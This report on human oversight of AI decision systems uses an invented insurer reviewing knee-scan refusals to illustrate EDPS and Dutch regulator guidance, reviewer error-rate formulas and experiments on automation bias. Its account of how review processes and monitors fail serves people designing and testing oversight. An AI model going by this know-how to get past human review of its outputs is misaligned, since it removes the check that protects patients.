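Overriding the system on one file doesn't help the next patient. The EDPS therefore recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets a reviewer who suspects a systemic problem pause or halt the whole system without risk of reprisal. If a reviewer finds three missed physiotherapy letters the morning after a software update, the update has probably broken something, and colleagues may already be signing the resulting refusals. A pause should switch off the recommendations but let reviewers keep deciding cases, or patients will wait while the provider looks for the fault. The insurer therefore also needs enough reviewers to work without the software for a day or two.

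The EDPS wants deployers to keep and analyse records of overrides. These records can show where the software goes wrong, but they can also intimidate reviewers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes Polish employment offices where a handbook told staff that the system recorded any change they made, and staff rarely made changes. Logging only overrides makes it seem that only disagreement needs explaining. An insurer should record agreements in the same detail and question unexplained agreements as readily as unexplained overrides.

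If a wrong refusal still gets through review, the EDPS recommends analysing its root causes and warns against scapegoating the reviewer who signed it. Investigators who stop at reprimanding the reviewer will miss faults in the software, such as a failure to read the last four pages of a fax.

### Workload limits and second reviewers

A reviewer who has no time to look for contrary evidence can do little except accept the system's output. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and compulsory "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. It gives no numbers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that no single time limit suits every decision, and suggests going through the process several times with reviewers to see how long they need.

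The insurer could time its reviewers on old files whose decisive page it already knows. If a careful review takes 15 minutes and a shift has six hours of review time, the limit would be 24 files per shift. Managers may be tempted to treat that limit as a target, which the Dutch authority warns against. The limit protects patients only if a reviewer with difficult files can stop at 17 without having to justify leaving the other seven.

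The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently review decisions that have legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. Its report describes two ways to do this. In a sequential review, the second person sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel review, each decides without knowing the other's answer, so that the first judgment can't sway the second.

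Suppose the software wrongly proposes 20 refusals, and each reviewer misses one in five of them. A single reviewer lets four through on average. If a refusal needs two signatures and the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the average falls to 0.8 (20 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the second reviewer just copies the first, it stays at four. Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between, even when they work in parallel, because they use the same screen and a missing page can mislead them both. The draft European standard has a clause on keeping reviewers independent, but only for remote biometric identification.

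The EDPS item, taken literally, would cover most refusals by a health insurer and double the clinicians' hours. But the EDPS also wants oversight to be proportionate to the risk. One reviewer seems enough for most refusals of knee scans, because the doctor can send in a missing document and a short delay seldom does lasting harm. A second specialist would be much more useful in reviewing refusals of cancer treatment.

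### Checking that reviewers notice errors

When a system is usually right, its reviewers see few mistakes and their attention fades. Airport security addresses this with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS presents as a model. At unpredictable moments, the software inserts a fictional weapon into the X-ray image of a bag and tells the screener at once whether they caught it. The EDPS checklist includes planting similar errors and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond, provided the tests don't disrupt their work or affect anyone's case. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls the same technique mystery shopping.

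The insurer could take a closed file that contains a physiotherapist's letter, attach a recommendation to refuse, and put it in the queue. If the reviewer signs, the screen shows them the letter, and no refusal goes out.

A few such tests give only a rough estimate of one reviewer's detection rate. Someone who catches 8 out of 10 seeded errors might have a true rate from about 44% to 97%. With 40 out of 50, the range narrows to about 66% to 90%, but 50 tests take ten working weeks at one seeded file a day. Until then, the insurer learns more by pooling the results of all its reviewers, which shows whether the process works but not which reviewers need help.

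The Dutch authority also suggests adding random cases that the algorithm did not select. The insurer could mix a few requests that the software would have approved into the queue of proposed refusals, without marking them. Reviewers could then no longer assume that every file probably deserves refusal, and they might also catch some unsafe approvals.

An audit of past decisions comes too late to help the patient, but it finds more errors if the sample is well chosen. The EDPS wants samples to include both favourable and unfavourable outcomes, and its report recommends checking more of the cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Suppose the insurer decides 1,000 requests and refuses 200 of them, 20 wrongly. A random 10% sample would contain about 20 refusals, two of them wrong. If the auditor still reads 100 files but selects 60 from the refusals, the sample should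 contain about six wrong ones.

The EDPS also recommends periodic tests of how well reviewers decide without the system. Skills fade when software does most of the work, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators, and a reviewer who can no longer judge a knee file unaided can't judge the software's recommendation on it. The tests also give the insurer a baseline. If reviewers find the physiotherapist's letter more often without the recommendation than with it, the recommendation is making their reviews worse. To prevent habituation, the EDPS suggests rotating people between tasks, though a clinician should rotate only among subjects they know.

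The EDPS lists the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides among the measures that deployers could report to management. The frequency of overrides has the same weakness as the agreement rate in the VioGén audit, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens treats it only as a starting point for further investigation.

### Competence and training

The EDPS checklist includes an item on whether people are qualified in the relevant field. The EDPS gave the reason in its earlier report: nobody can challenge a finding in an MRI image, for instance, without knowing radiology. It names no degrees or licences. Instead, it recommends an up-to-date competency matrix, a table of what the deployer looks for in candidates for each role that involves a critical system. The insurer's might look like this invented one:

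| Role | Knowledge of the subject | Knowledge of the system | How the person shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer of knee requests | Licensed clinician who has treated knee injuries and knows the policy's criteria | Its usual mistakes and what its score means | Decides test files correctly without the software |
| Second reviewer for cancer treatment | Specialist in the treatment requested | The same | Gives sound reasons without seeing the first reviewer's answer |
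| Auditor | Enough medicine to recognise a doubtful refusal | Statistics and the history of software versions | Finds a planted pattern of errors in old logs |

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens likewise wants reviewers to know enough to make the decision themselves and to understand generally how the algorithm reaches its results. Where one person can't master both, as may happen in medicine, it suggests a "team in the loop" of subject experts and colleagues who understand the software. Training has limits, though. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that respondents to the consultation described some algorithms as virtually impossible to follow. If that is true of the insurer's software, the insurer needs different software more than it needs better reviewers.

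The EDPS and the Dutch authority largely agree on what training should cover:

- what the system can and can't do, which inputs affect its output most, and how often it is wrong
- known failures, which reviewers practise spotting in realistic exercises
- automation bias, and the opposite tendency to distrust an algorithm that is usually right
- how to reject an output, correct the data or regain control from the system, and whom to tell about a problem
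- the purpose of the review, including which kind of mistake does more harm
- criteria for judgment calls that have no clear right answer
- when to ask the people affected for more information, and the burden that this puts on them

Practice with failures has the best support of these, because the EDPS cites research in which people who had encountered system failures in training showed less automation bias. A lecture on the bias is easier to arrange but probably does less, as the results for Skitka's forewarned students suggest. Some training may be compulsory, since the Dutch authority cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its staff so that they don't accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

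Good training does little good if managers pressure reviewers to decide a certain way. The authority gives the example of an intermediary that assesses claims for insurers and instructs both its software designers and its reviewers not to favour policyholders too often. Even a reviewer with expert knowledge of knees could refuse a knee scan under those instructions. The EDPS similarly asks for "fitting intentions", a commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected, and places much of the responsibility for these on the employer.

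The EDPS wants deployers to reconsider the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because a change in its logic can make earlier training obsolete. If a new version of the insurer's software read faxes perfectly but confused left and right knees, reviewers who had learned to look for unread pages would be looking for the wrong mistake. The insurer should collect examples of the new version's errors before its release and retrain reviewers on them. The EDPS also recommends refresher training for senior managers, who decide how much time reviewers get.

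### The knee scan, screen by screen

The screen and record below are invented. They apply the advice to one case and add some details that no regulator has prescribed.

When the reviewer opens the request, the screen shows the doctor's form, all 16 pages of notes and the policy clause on physiotherapy, but nothing from the AI system. The reviewer reads the file and enters a first judgment. The screen then shows the system's recommendation, its score of 80% and its reason, with links to the clause and the pages the system read. It also states plainly that the system could not read pages 13 to 16.

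The reviewer can now approve the scan, refuse it, or ask for a colleague's opinion. The three buttons are the same size and colour, and none is selected in advance. The reviewer must give a short reason for each choice and then sign the case, and can sign only one case at a time. A separate button, visible throughout, pauses the system's recommendations for everyone.

The first judgment takes time because the reviewer has to read the file before getting help from the software. The insurer could reserve this step for proposed refusals and let the software keep approving clear requests alone.

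The system then stores a record of the case:

| Field | Invented entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Case | K-20417, prior authorization, MRI of left knee | Finding the file on appeal |
| System version | 4.2, installed 2 November 2026 | Linking errors to an update |
| AI output | Refuse | Comparison with the final decision |
| Confidence score | 80% | Checking calibration later |
| System's ground | Clause 7.3 requires six weeks of physiotherapy; none found | Tracing the decision to its basis |
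| Pages the system read | Form; notes, pages 1–12 of 16 | Showing what it missed |
| Reviewer | R-118, family doctor, licence checked in October 2026 | Confirming competence |
| File opened | 10:31 | Measuring review time |
| Documents the reviewer opened | Form; notes, pages 1–16; clause 7.3 | Distinguishing review from rubber-stamping |
| First judgment | Approve, 10:42, before the output appeared | Showing whether the output swayed the reviewer |
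| Final decision | Approve (override) | Calculating the override rate |
| Recorded rationale | "Eight weeks of physiotherapy documented, p. 14; criterion met." | Letting someone else check the decision |
| Approval action | Signed for this case only, 10:46 | Proving that a person released the decision |
| Second reviewer | Not required | Confirming that grave cases got one |
| Seeded error | No (hidden from the reviewer until after signing) | Keeping tests out of the real statistics |
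| Follow-up | Unread fax pages reported to provider | Preventing the next error |

The record of a rubber-stamped refusal, by contrast, would show that the reviewer opened the file at 14:02:10 and signed at 14:02:58 without opening any of the notes, and the rationale would read "criteria not met". An auditor could find such records in seconds. But a reviewer who knew this could click through all 16 pages without reading them, so the insurer would still need seeded errors.

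The record refers to page 14 instead of copying it, which keeps medical details out of a log that auditors and engineers may read. Logging practice may become more uniform, since the logging part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for enquiry in May 2026. A standard for what AI systems log may not cover the reviewer's reasons, in which case the insurer would have to collect them itself.

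### When the system needs too much correction

A good review process can keep a poorly designed system in use. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm has a deficient design, and that deployers should not put it into production until they have properly mitigated the risks. Human review is a weak substitute for that mitigation because some errors are subtle and no reviewer catches them all.

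The EDPS doesn't say what override rate is too high. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 refusals the insurer's software proposes are wrong, and that its reviewers catch 80% of them. They would log 160 overrides, which might look like good oversight, but 40 patients would wrongly go without care. It would be hard to call such software fit to recommend refusals. Less careful reviewers would override it less often, which would make the software look better. The insurer therefore can't rely on the override rate to tell whether the software is good enough. It needs experts to check a sample of recommendations against complete files before launch. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also advises testing the software together with its reviewers at that stage.

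If the software fails that check, the insurer may not have to scrap it, because software that is poor at recognising which requests to refuse may still be good at recognising which to approve. The insurer could let the software approve the clear cases and pass the others to a clinician with a list of what it found and which pages it couldn't read, but no recommendation.

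## When a reviewer lowers the error rate

The guidance assumes that reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. They do introduce some, for example when a clinician misreads a date and overturns a correct decision. Whether review lowers the error rate depends on how often the system is wrong, what share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and what share of its correct outputs the reviewer changes to wrong ones.

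### The break-even condition

Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The reviewer misses e(1 − c) of all cases and creates new errors in (1 − e)w of them, so the final error rate is:

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review helps only if this is lower than e, which means that the reviewer must correct more errors than they create. Rearranged, the condition is:

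w < ec / (1 − e)

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly changes 1% of right ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases under two systems.

| | System wrong in 5% of cases | System wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 200 | 40 |
| New errors the reviewer creates | 95 | 99 |
| Errors after review | 295 | 139 |

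The reviewer is equally good in both columns. The more accurate system leaves far fewer errors to correct but slightly more right outputs to spoil, so review adds a net 39 errors. This reviewer lowers the number of errors only if the system's error rate is above about 1.6%. At an error rate of 5%, review would still help if w were 3%, but at an error rate of 1%, it helps only if w is below about 0.6%.

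### When one kind of mistake does more harm

An error count gives the same weight to a wrongly refused scan and a wrongly approved one, even if a wrongful refusal does five times as much harm.

If all 10,000 outputs are proposed refusals, the system's errors are wrongful refusals and the reviewer's new errors are mistaken approvals. Counting a wrongful refusal as 5 units of harm and a mistaken approval as 1, the 1% system causes 100 × 5 = 500 units of harm without review and 40 × 5 + 99 = 299 with it. Review cuts the harm by about 40%, even though it raises the number of errors from 100 to 139.

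If the outputs are proposed approvals, the weights are reversed, so a wrongful approval that the reviewer misses counts as 1 unit of harm and a wrongful refusal that the reviewer introduces counts as 5. For the system with a 5% error rate, review reduces the errors from 500 to 295, but 95 of those are new wrongful refusals. The harm therefore rises from 500 units to 200 + 95 × 5 = 675.

In general, the limit on w is ec/(1 − e) multiplied by the harm of an error the reviewer corrects and divided by the harm of one they create. This calculation expresses in numbers the argument for laws that require a clinician to review refusals but not approvals. The factor of five is invented, though, and would be different for an approval of risky surgery.

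### Sensitivity and the threshold for stepping in

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments from uncertain evidence. The theory separates two things that determine c and w. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias reflects the reviewer's threshold, which is how much evidence of an error they need before stepping in.

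A reviewer who lowers the threshold for overriding the AI corrects more errors but also makes more right outputs wrong. To raise c without raising w, the reviewer must get better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, for instance by seeing page 14 of the fax or knowing more about knees.

The usual measure of sensitivity is d′, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies to checking AI-assisted work. In the notation used here, d′ = z(c) − z(w), where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For the reviewer above, it is 0.25 − (−2.33) = 2.58. If the reviewer keeps this sensitivity and moves only the threshold, the standard model (two bell curves of equal width) gives these results for 10,000 cases:

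| Threshold for stepping in | w | c | Errors after review, 5% system | Errors after review, 1% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.1% | 30% | 357 | 79 |
| High | 0.5% | 50% | 297 | 99 |
| Original | 1% | 60% | 295 | 139 |
| Low | 5% | 83% | 562 | 512 |

The reviewer can therefore still reduce errors with the 1% system, but only by stepping in when the evidence is very strong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives a formula for the best threshold for stepping in. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful and the system is wrong once in 100 cases, the reviewer should change an output only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a right one. If missing an error is five times as harmful as changing a correct output, the threshold falls to about 20. A letter documenting eight weeks of physiotherapy would probably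 meet either threshold, but a vague feeling that the patient deserves a scan would not.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that measures such as accuracy can hide a shift in the threshold. For example, the reviewers in the two middle rows of the table leave almost the same number of errors with the 5% system, 297 and 295, but the more cautious reviewer misses about 250 of the system's errors and the other misses 200. If the outputs are refusals of care, about 50 more patients wrongly go without care under the more cautious reviewer.

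### Why reviewers miss rare errors

People searching for a target miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect mainly to a change in threshold, with little change in sensitivity. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one. According to a leading account, they also have a separate threshold for giving up the search. A claims reviewer who has opened 200 files with nothing wrong in them might likewise stop at page 10 of the next one. Most of this research concerns visual search,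 so applying it to reading files is plausible but less certain.

Part of the effect may be sensible. If missed errors and false alarms are equally harmful, the best of the four thresholds in the table above for the 1% system catches only 30% of its errors. That threshold is a bad choice if the missed errors are refusals of cancer treatment.

The effect also means c is likely to fall as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking highly accurate output can therefore cost more, and cites work by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. It adds that an increase in volume can outweigh a gain in accuracy. For example, if AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

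The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* tested seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and it also increased false alarms. An insurer that plants errors should therefore check whether its reviewers also start to override sound outputs. Caruso and colleagues, however, describe experiments in which feedback on every case made people more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because it kept confirming that nothing was there.

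### When a second reviewer helps

Official guidance recommends a second reviewer for some decisions. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84% only if their misses are independent, because then both miss 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4).

A second reviewer adds less when the same obstacle stops both reviewers from finding an error. Suppose that in 20 of 100 wrong refusals the decisive page never reached the insurer, so neither reviewer can find the error on screen. If each reviewer independently catches 75% of the other 80, each catches 60 and together they catch 75. They would catch 84 together if each had an independent 60% chance of catching any of the 100 errors.

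In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) found that AI reviewers missed partly overlapping sets of errors. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In all seven of the errors that no system caught, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Human reviewers may differ, but they plausibly also have trouble noticing missing information.

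A second reviewer can also create errors. If either reviewer may change an output and their mistakes are independent, w rises from 1% to about 2%. Errors after review then fall from 295 to 269 with the 5% system but rise from 139 to 213 with the 1% system. If both reviewers must agree to a change, c falls to 36% and w to 0.01%. That leaves 65 errors with the 1% system, fewer than with no review, but 321 with the 5% system, more than with a single reviewer. A rule that requires two reviewers should therefore specify what happens when they disagree.

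Adding still more people doesn't always help. In the labelling experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling more judgments reduced misses in most conditions. It failed in one condition where targets were rare and individuals missed more than half of them, because the majority then usually missed them too.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

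The formula doesn't explain why a reviewer's c is low or w is high. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to diagnose this. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is effective at it if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The person can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives them only a "pseudo-option", as does an override that the insurer ignores by default.
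- **Epistemic access.** They know enough about the situation, including the risk and what an intervention would do. They don't need perfect knowledge, but the knee reviewer does need to see the physiotherapist's letter.
- **Self-control.** They can decide what to do and carry it out, which includes keeping their attention on the task. Someone whose job of watching self-driving cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander fails this condition.
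- **Fitting intentions.** They want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides high rankings of people of colour may meet the other three conditions but not this one.

Competence helps a reviewer meet the other conditions, so it isn't a separate one. An expert is more likely to notice a problem and to use their power well.

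Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. On this view, a reviewer who could not see page 14 is not responsible for failing to act on it, even if their name is on the refusal letter.

The conditions can help explain why a review fails, but meeting them doesn't show that it succeeds. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because that depends on context. An insurer could reasonably believe that its reviewers met all four conditions even when w was 1%, above the break-even point of 0.6%.

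### The Dagstuhl framework

The framework by Gaube and colleagues came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so it calls for weighing errors as well as counting them. It distinguishes three aims, each more demanding than the last:

1. **Handover.** A person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. At the insurer, this would happen when the software can't read a fax.
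2. **Error detection.** The person notices that an output is wrong and decides whether to override it, including when the system reports no problem.
3. **Synergy.** The person and the system together do better than either would alone. The person must correct wrong outputs and also leave right ones in place.

Testing for synergy also requires the reviewer's error rate without the system. With the 5% system, review reduces the error rate to 2.95%. If the same reviewer working alone would be wrong in 2% of cases, the combination makes fewer errors than the software alone but more than the reviewer alone. It might still be worth having because it is faster, but the insurer couldn't claim that it improves accuracy.

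The framework also divides oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone corrects individual outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, people such as developers look for patterns across many cases and change the system or the way staff use it. In the compliance layer, someone enforces the law and contracts, for example by requiring the provider to retrain the model.

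At the insurer, the reviewer who finds the letter on page 14 works in the real-time layer and can help one patient. A developer who learns that the software skips the last pages of long faxes can fix the fault for everyone. In the formula, the reviewer determines c and w, and the developer reduces e. Reviewers and developers have to communicate, because a fix that cuts e from 5% to 1% could make a useful reviewer harmful unless the reviewer's threshold also changes.

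Gaube and colleagues tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what showed that each of two overseers might leave the responsibility to the other. This shows that the framework can expose gaps in a plan, but not that following it reduces errors.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and found two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. They defer to wrong outputs, so c is too low, and override right ones, so w is too high.

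The second flaw is that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. If a law requires a person to check every output, an agency can adopt a system that the public would otherwise reject. Green discusses the 2016 *Loomis* case, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, partly because they could disregard it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can also blame the frontline employee for not stepping in.

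Comparing a system's errors with and without human review shows whether to keep the reviewers, but not whether to adopt the system. Suppose an agency's staff used to make 200 errors in 10,000 cases. The agency then buys a system that makes 500 errors in the same number of cases, which its reviewers reduce to 295. It can truthfully report that review prevents 205 errors, although residents are worse off than before it bought the system.

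Green would therefore shift the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. It could not start until the public had been able to review and approve that justification.

### Testing and institutional distrust

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), child-welfare call workers who saw erroneous risk scores used other information to avoid many of the errors. This is evidence that people can sometimes oversee an algorithm, but it doesn't show that they usually can.

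Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts much of Green's case and asks how to design institutions assuming overseers will sometimes fail. Laux borrows from democratic theory, in which elections, courts and the separation of powers make government more trustworthy because they don't rely on officials being good. From this, Laux derives six principles: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability (including through the courts) and transparency.

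For an AI system, that could mean rotating auditors so they don't grow too close to a vendor, and letting the people affected challenge a failed review. The principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on every year has less time to learn how a system fails, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. Laux also doubts that pooling the judgments of only two people improves the result and would add a third, but warns that groups can amplify their members' errors.

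Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check whether oversight works. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer has had training. This is cheap, but a deployer could pass while its reviewers missed most errors. An auditor can instead test whether overseers notice wrong outputs and override them correctly, but this takes expertise and money and may need repeating after each change of software or staff. As one compromise, they suggest starting with the checklist and testing where its results are unclear.

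Testing seems worth the effort for decisions as serious as refusing medical care. It directly addresses the first flaw Green describes but does less about the second. A test can show that reviewers catch 60% of errors, but someone still has to decide whether a system that needs so much correction should be in use, and who is responsible for the 40% that reviewers miss.

### Measuring c and w

Theory can show which values of c and w would make review worthwhile, but real reviewers' values have to be measured, and they change with the circumstances. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people overseeing AI agents resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had just visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed one task correctly since the failure. The samples are small, but they suggest that a single figure for c could be misleading.

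Seeded errors can be used to estimate c, but the estimate may be too high. The planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and they make errors more common, which can lower the reviewer's threshold for flagging one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), on measuring the time AI saves, also notes that seeded defects can overstate detection.

To estimate w, the insurer needs experts to check the outputs that reviewers changed and to establish how many of the system's outputs were right before review. Experts can fairly easily check whether a physiotherapy letter is missing, but it may be impossible to judge fairness without first choosing a standard, because definitions of fairness can conflict. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that without an agreed correct outcome it is hard to show that automation bias has distorted an overseer's decision.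 They conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only viable way to prove it.

The samples also have to be large. As a rule of thumb, if the limit on the error rate is L, it takes about 3/L consecutive error-free checks to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below L. *Counting the Bandages* uses this rule to work out when a deployer can skip review. In its example, skipping review was acceptable if the error rate was below 4.5%, which takes about 67 error-free checks to show. The deployer could have skipped review, but only because someone had counted the errors in 140 of the AI system's briefs and found no natural ones.

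By the same rule, the insurer would need about 500 right outputs in a row that the reviewer of the 1% system left alone to show that w is below 0.6%. An expert would also have to confirm that all 500 were right.

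## Experiments on the reviewer's screen and approval step

A change to the reviewer's screen is worth making if reviewers then correct more of the system's errors without overriding more of its correct outputs. Overall accuracy can't show this by itself. If a new screen makes people follow the AI more often, and the AI is usually right, their accuracy goes up even though they accept more of its mistakes. The most useful experiments therefore give people both right and wrong advice and report the results for each separately.

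*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, tested ways of presenting AI advice. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced correct advice. The presentation changed how often people followed the AI (their threshold, in signal detection terms) but not how well they told right advice from wrong (their sensitivity). Many features that designers add to help reviewers have had much the same effect.

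### Confidence scores

In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice when that confidence was well calibrated, and more likely to follow it when the AI was overconfident. An insurer that displays a badly calibrated score may therefore do more harm than one that displays none.

Even good confidence scores seem to have a modest effect. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores helped people adjust their trust but didn't on their own improve decisions. In another, the score on each prediction had little influence on trust, while the model's overall accuracy had much more. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on answering questions with AI help, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

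The score also affects how sure reviewers feel. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI displayed high certainty and 5.6 when it displayed low certainty. The difference is small, but it matters if an insurer sends cases to a second reviewer whenever the first feels unsure. The first reviewer's confidence depends partly on the AI's score, so it isn't an independent check on that score.

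### The trial of a traffic-light rating

The best recent evidence for a confidence display comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 72 doctors to one of two screens. All the doctors had training in using AI, and the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences required at least ten hours.

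Each doctor judged six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six recommendations. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues:

- **Benchmark accuracy.** A line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.
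- **A rating of the particular recommendation.** A number and a coloured light showed how confident three AI models were in it, on average.

The three rating models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Under the registered plan, the light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green only if the average was 100%, and orange in between. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 90%, an average of 70% would give a red light and an average of 95% an orange one.

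Graders scored each doctor's reasoning without knowing which screen the doctor had used. They assessed the diagnoses the doctor considered, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9 (P = 0.016). The cues therefore probably helped, but the benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

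A doctor could earn points by listing a finding that contradicted ChatGPT's diagnosis and still accept that diagnosis, so the result doesn't mean that doctors caught 7.6% more errors. The score is a reasonable measure of clinical thinking, but an insurer can't convert it into the share of wrong outputs that its reviewers would correct.

The trial also doesn't show which cue worked, because the same doctors saw both. This matters in practice because a line of text about overall accuracy is easy to add, while the rating requires three models to assess every case. The earlier finding that overall accuracy affects trust more than individual scores do suggests that the text had some effect. But doctors can't tell from overall accuracy which three recommendations are wrong, so if they directed their scrutiny better, the coloured light probably contributed. A trial with four groups (neither cue,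 the text alone, the light alone, and both) could separate the effects.

The share of wrong advice was also much higher than a deployer should tolerate. Suppose a red light appears on 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of 100 recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 40 of the 45 red lights mark real errors. If only 5 are wrong, 4 red lights mark real errors and 9 or 10 are false alarms. Reviewers who learn that most red lights are false alarms may start to ignore them, even though the rating is as good as before.

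### What happens when the rating models share the error

GPT-5.1 both gave the advice and helped to rate it. That may not have mattered much for the planted errors, since a model could recognise a flaw that it would not normally have produced. A model has more difficulty detecting its own mistakes. The other two models may miss them too, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

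Suppose all three models have learned the same outdated advice about a drug. ChatGPT wrongly recommends the drug, the three ratings average 97%, and the doctor sees an orange light. The ratings look like three independent opinions even though they all repeat the same mistake. If the doctor responds as people did to the overconfident AI in *Beyond Predictions*, the rating makes the doctor more likely to accept the wrong recommendation.

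In an invented example, an insurer's reviewers catch 40% of wrong refusals when they see no rating. When they see one, they catch 70% of the errors it marks red but only 20% of the others, because the lack of a red mark reassures them.

| Wrong refusals marked red | Caught among those marked red | Caught among the others | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| 40 of 100 | 28 | 12 | 40 |
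| 20 of 100 | 14 | 16 | 30 |

The rating helps only if it marks more than 40 of the 100 errors. Before introducing the rating, an insurer could check this by running the rating models on wrong refusals that patients successfully appealed. Those errors came from the software itself, so they are a better test than planted ones.

### Why explanations make wrong answers more convincing

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested researchers' earlier hope that explanations would help people notice an AI's bad reasoning and so catch its mistakes. Participants judged the tone of product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. They were no more accurate when they saw explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Explanations made them more likely to accept the answer whether or not it was right.

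Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlighted images showing what a model had relied on helped 457 clinicians diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Advice from a deliberately biased model cut the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw the highlighted images, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily have been chance.

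More recent work mostly confirms these results, and the largest experiment also measures both sides of the trade-off. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 laypeople whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person judged 12 images with and without AI advice. The advice was right on ten of the images and came with one of four displays.

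| What people saw with the AI's answer | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

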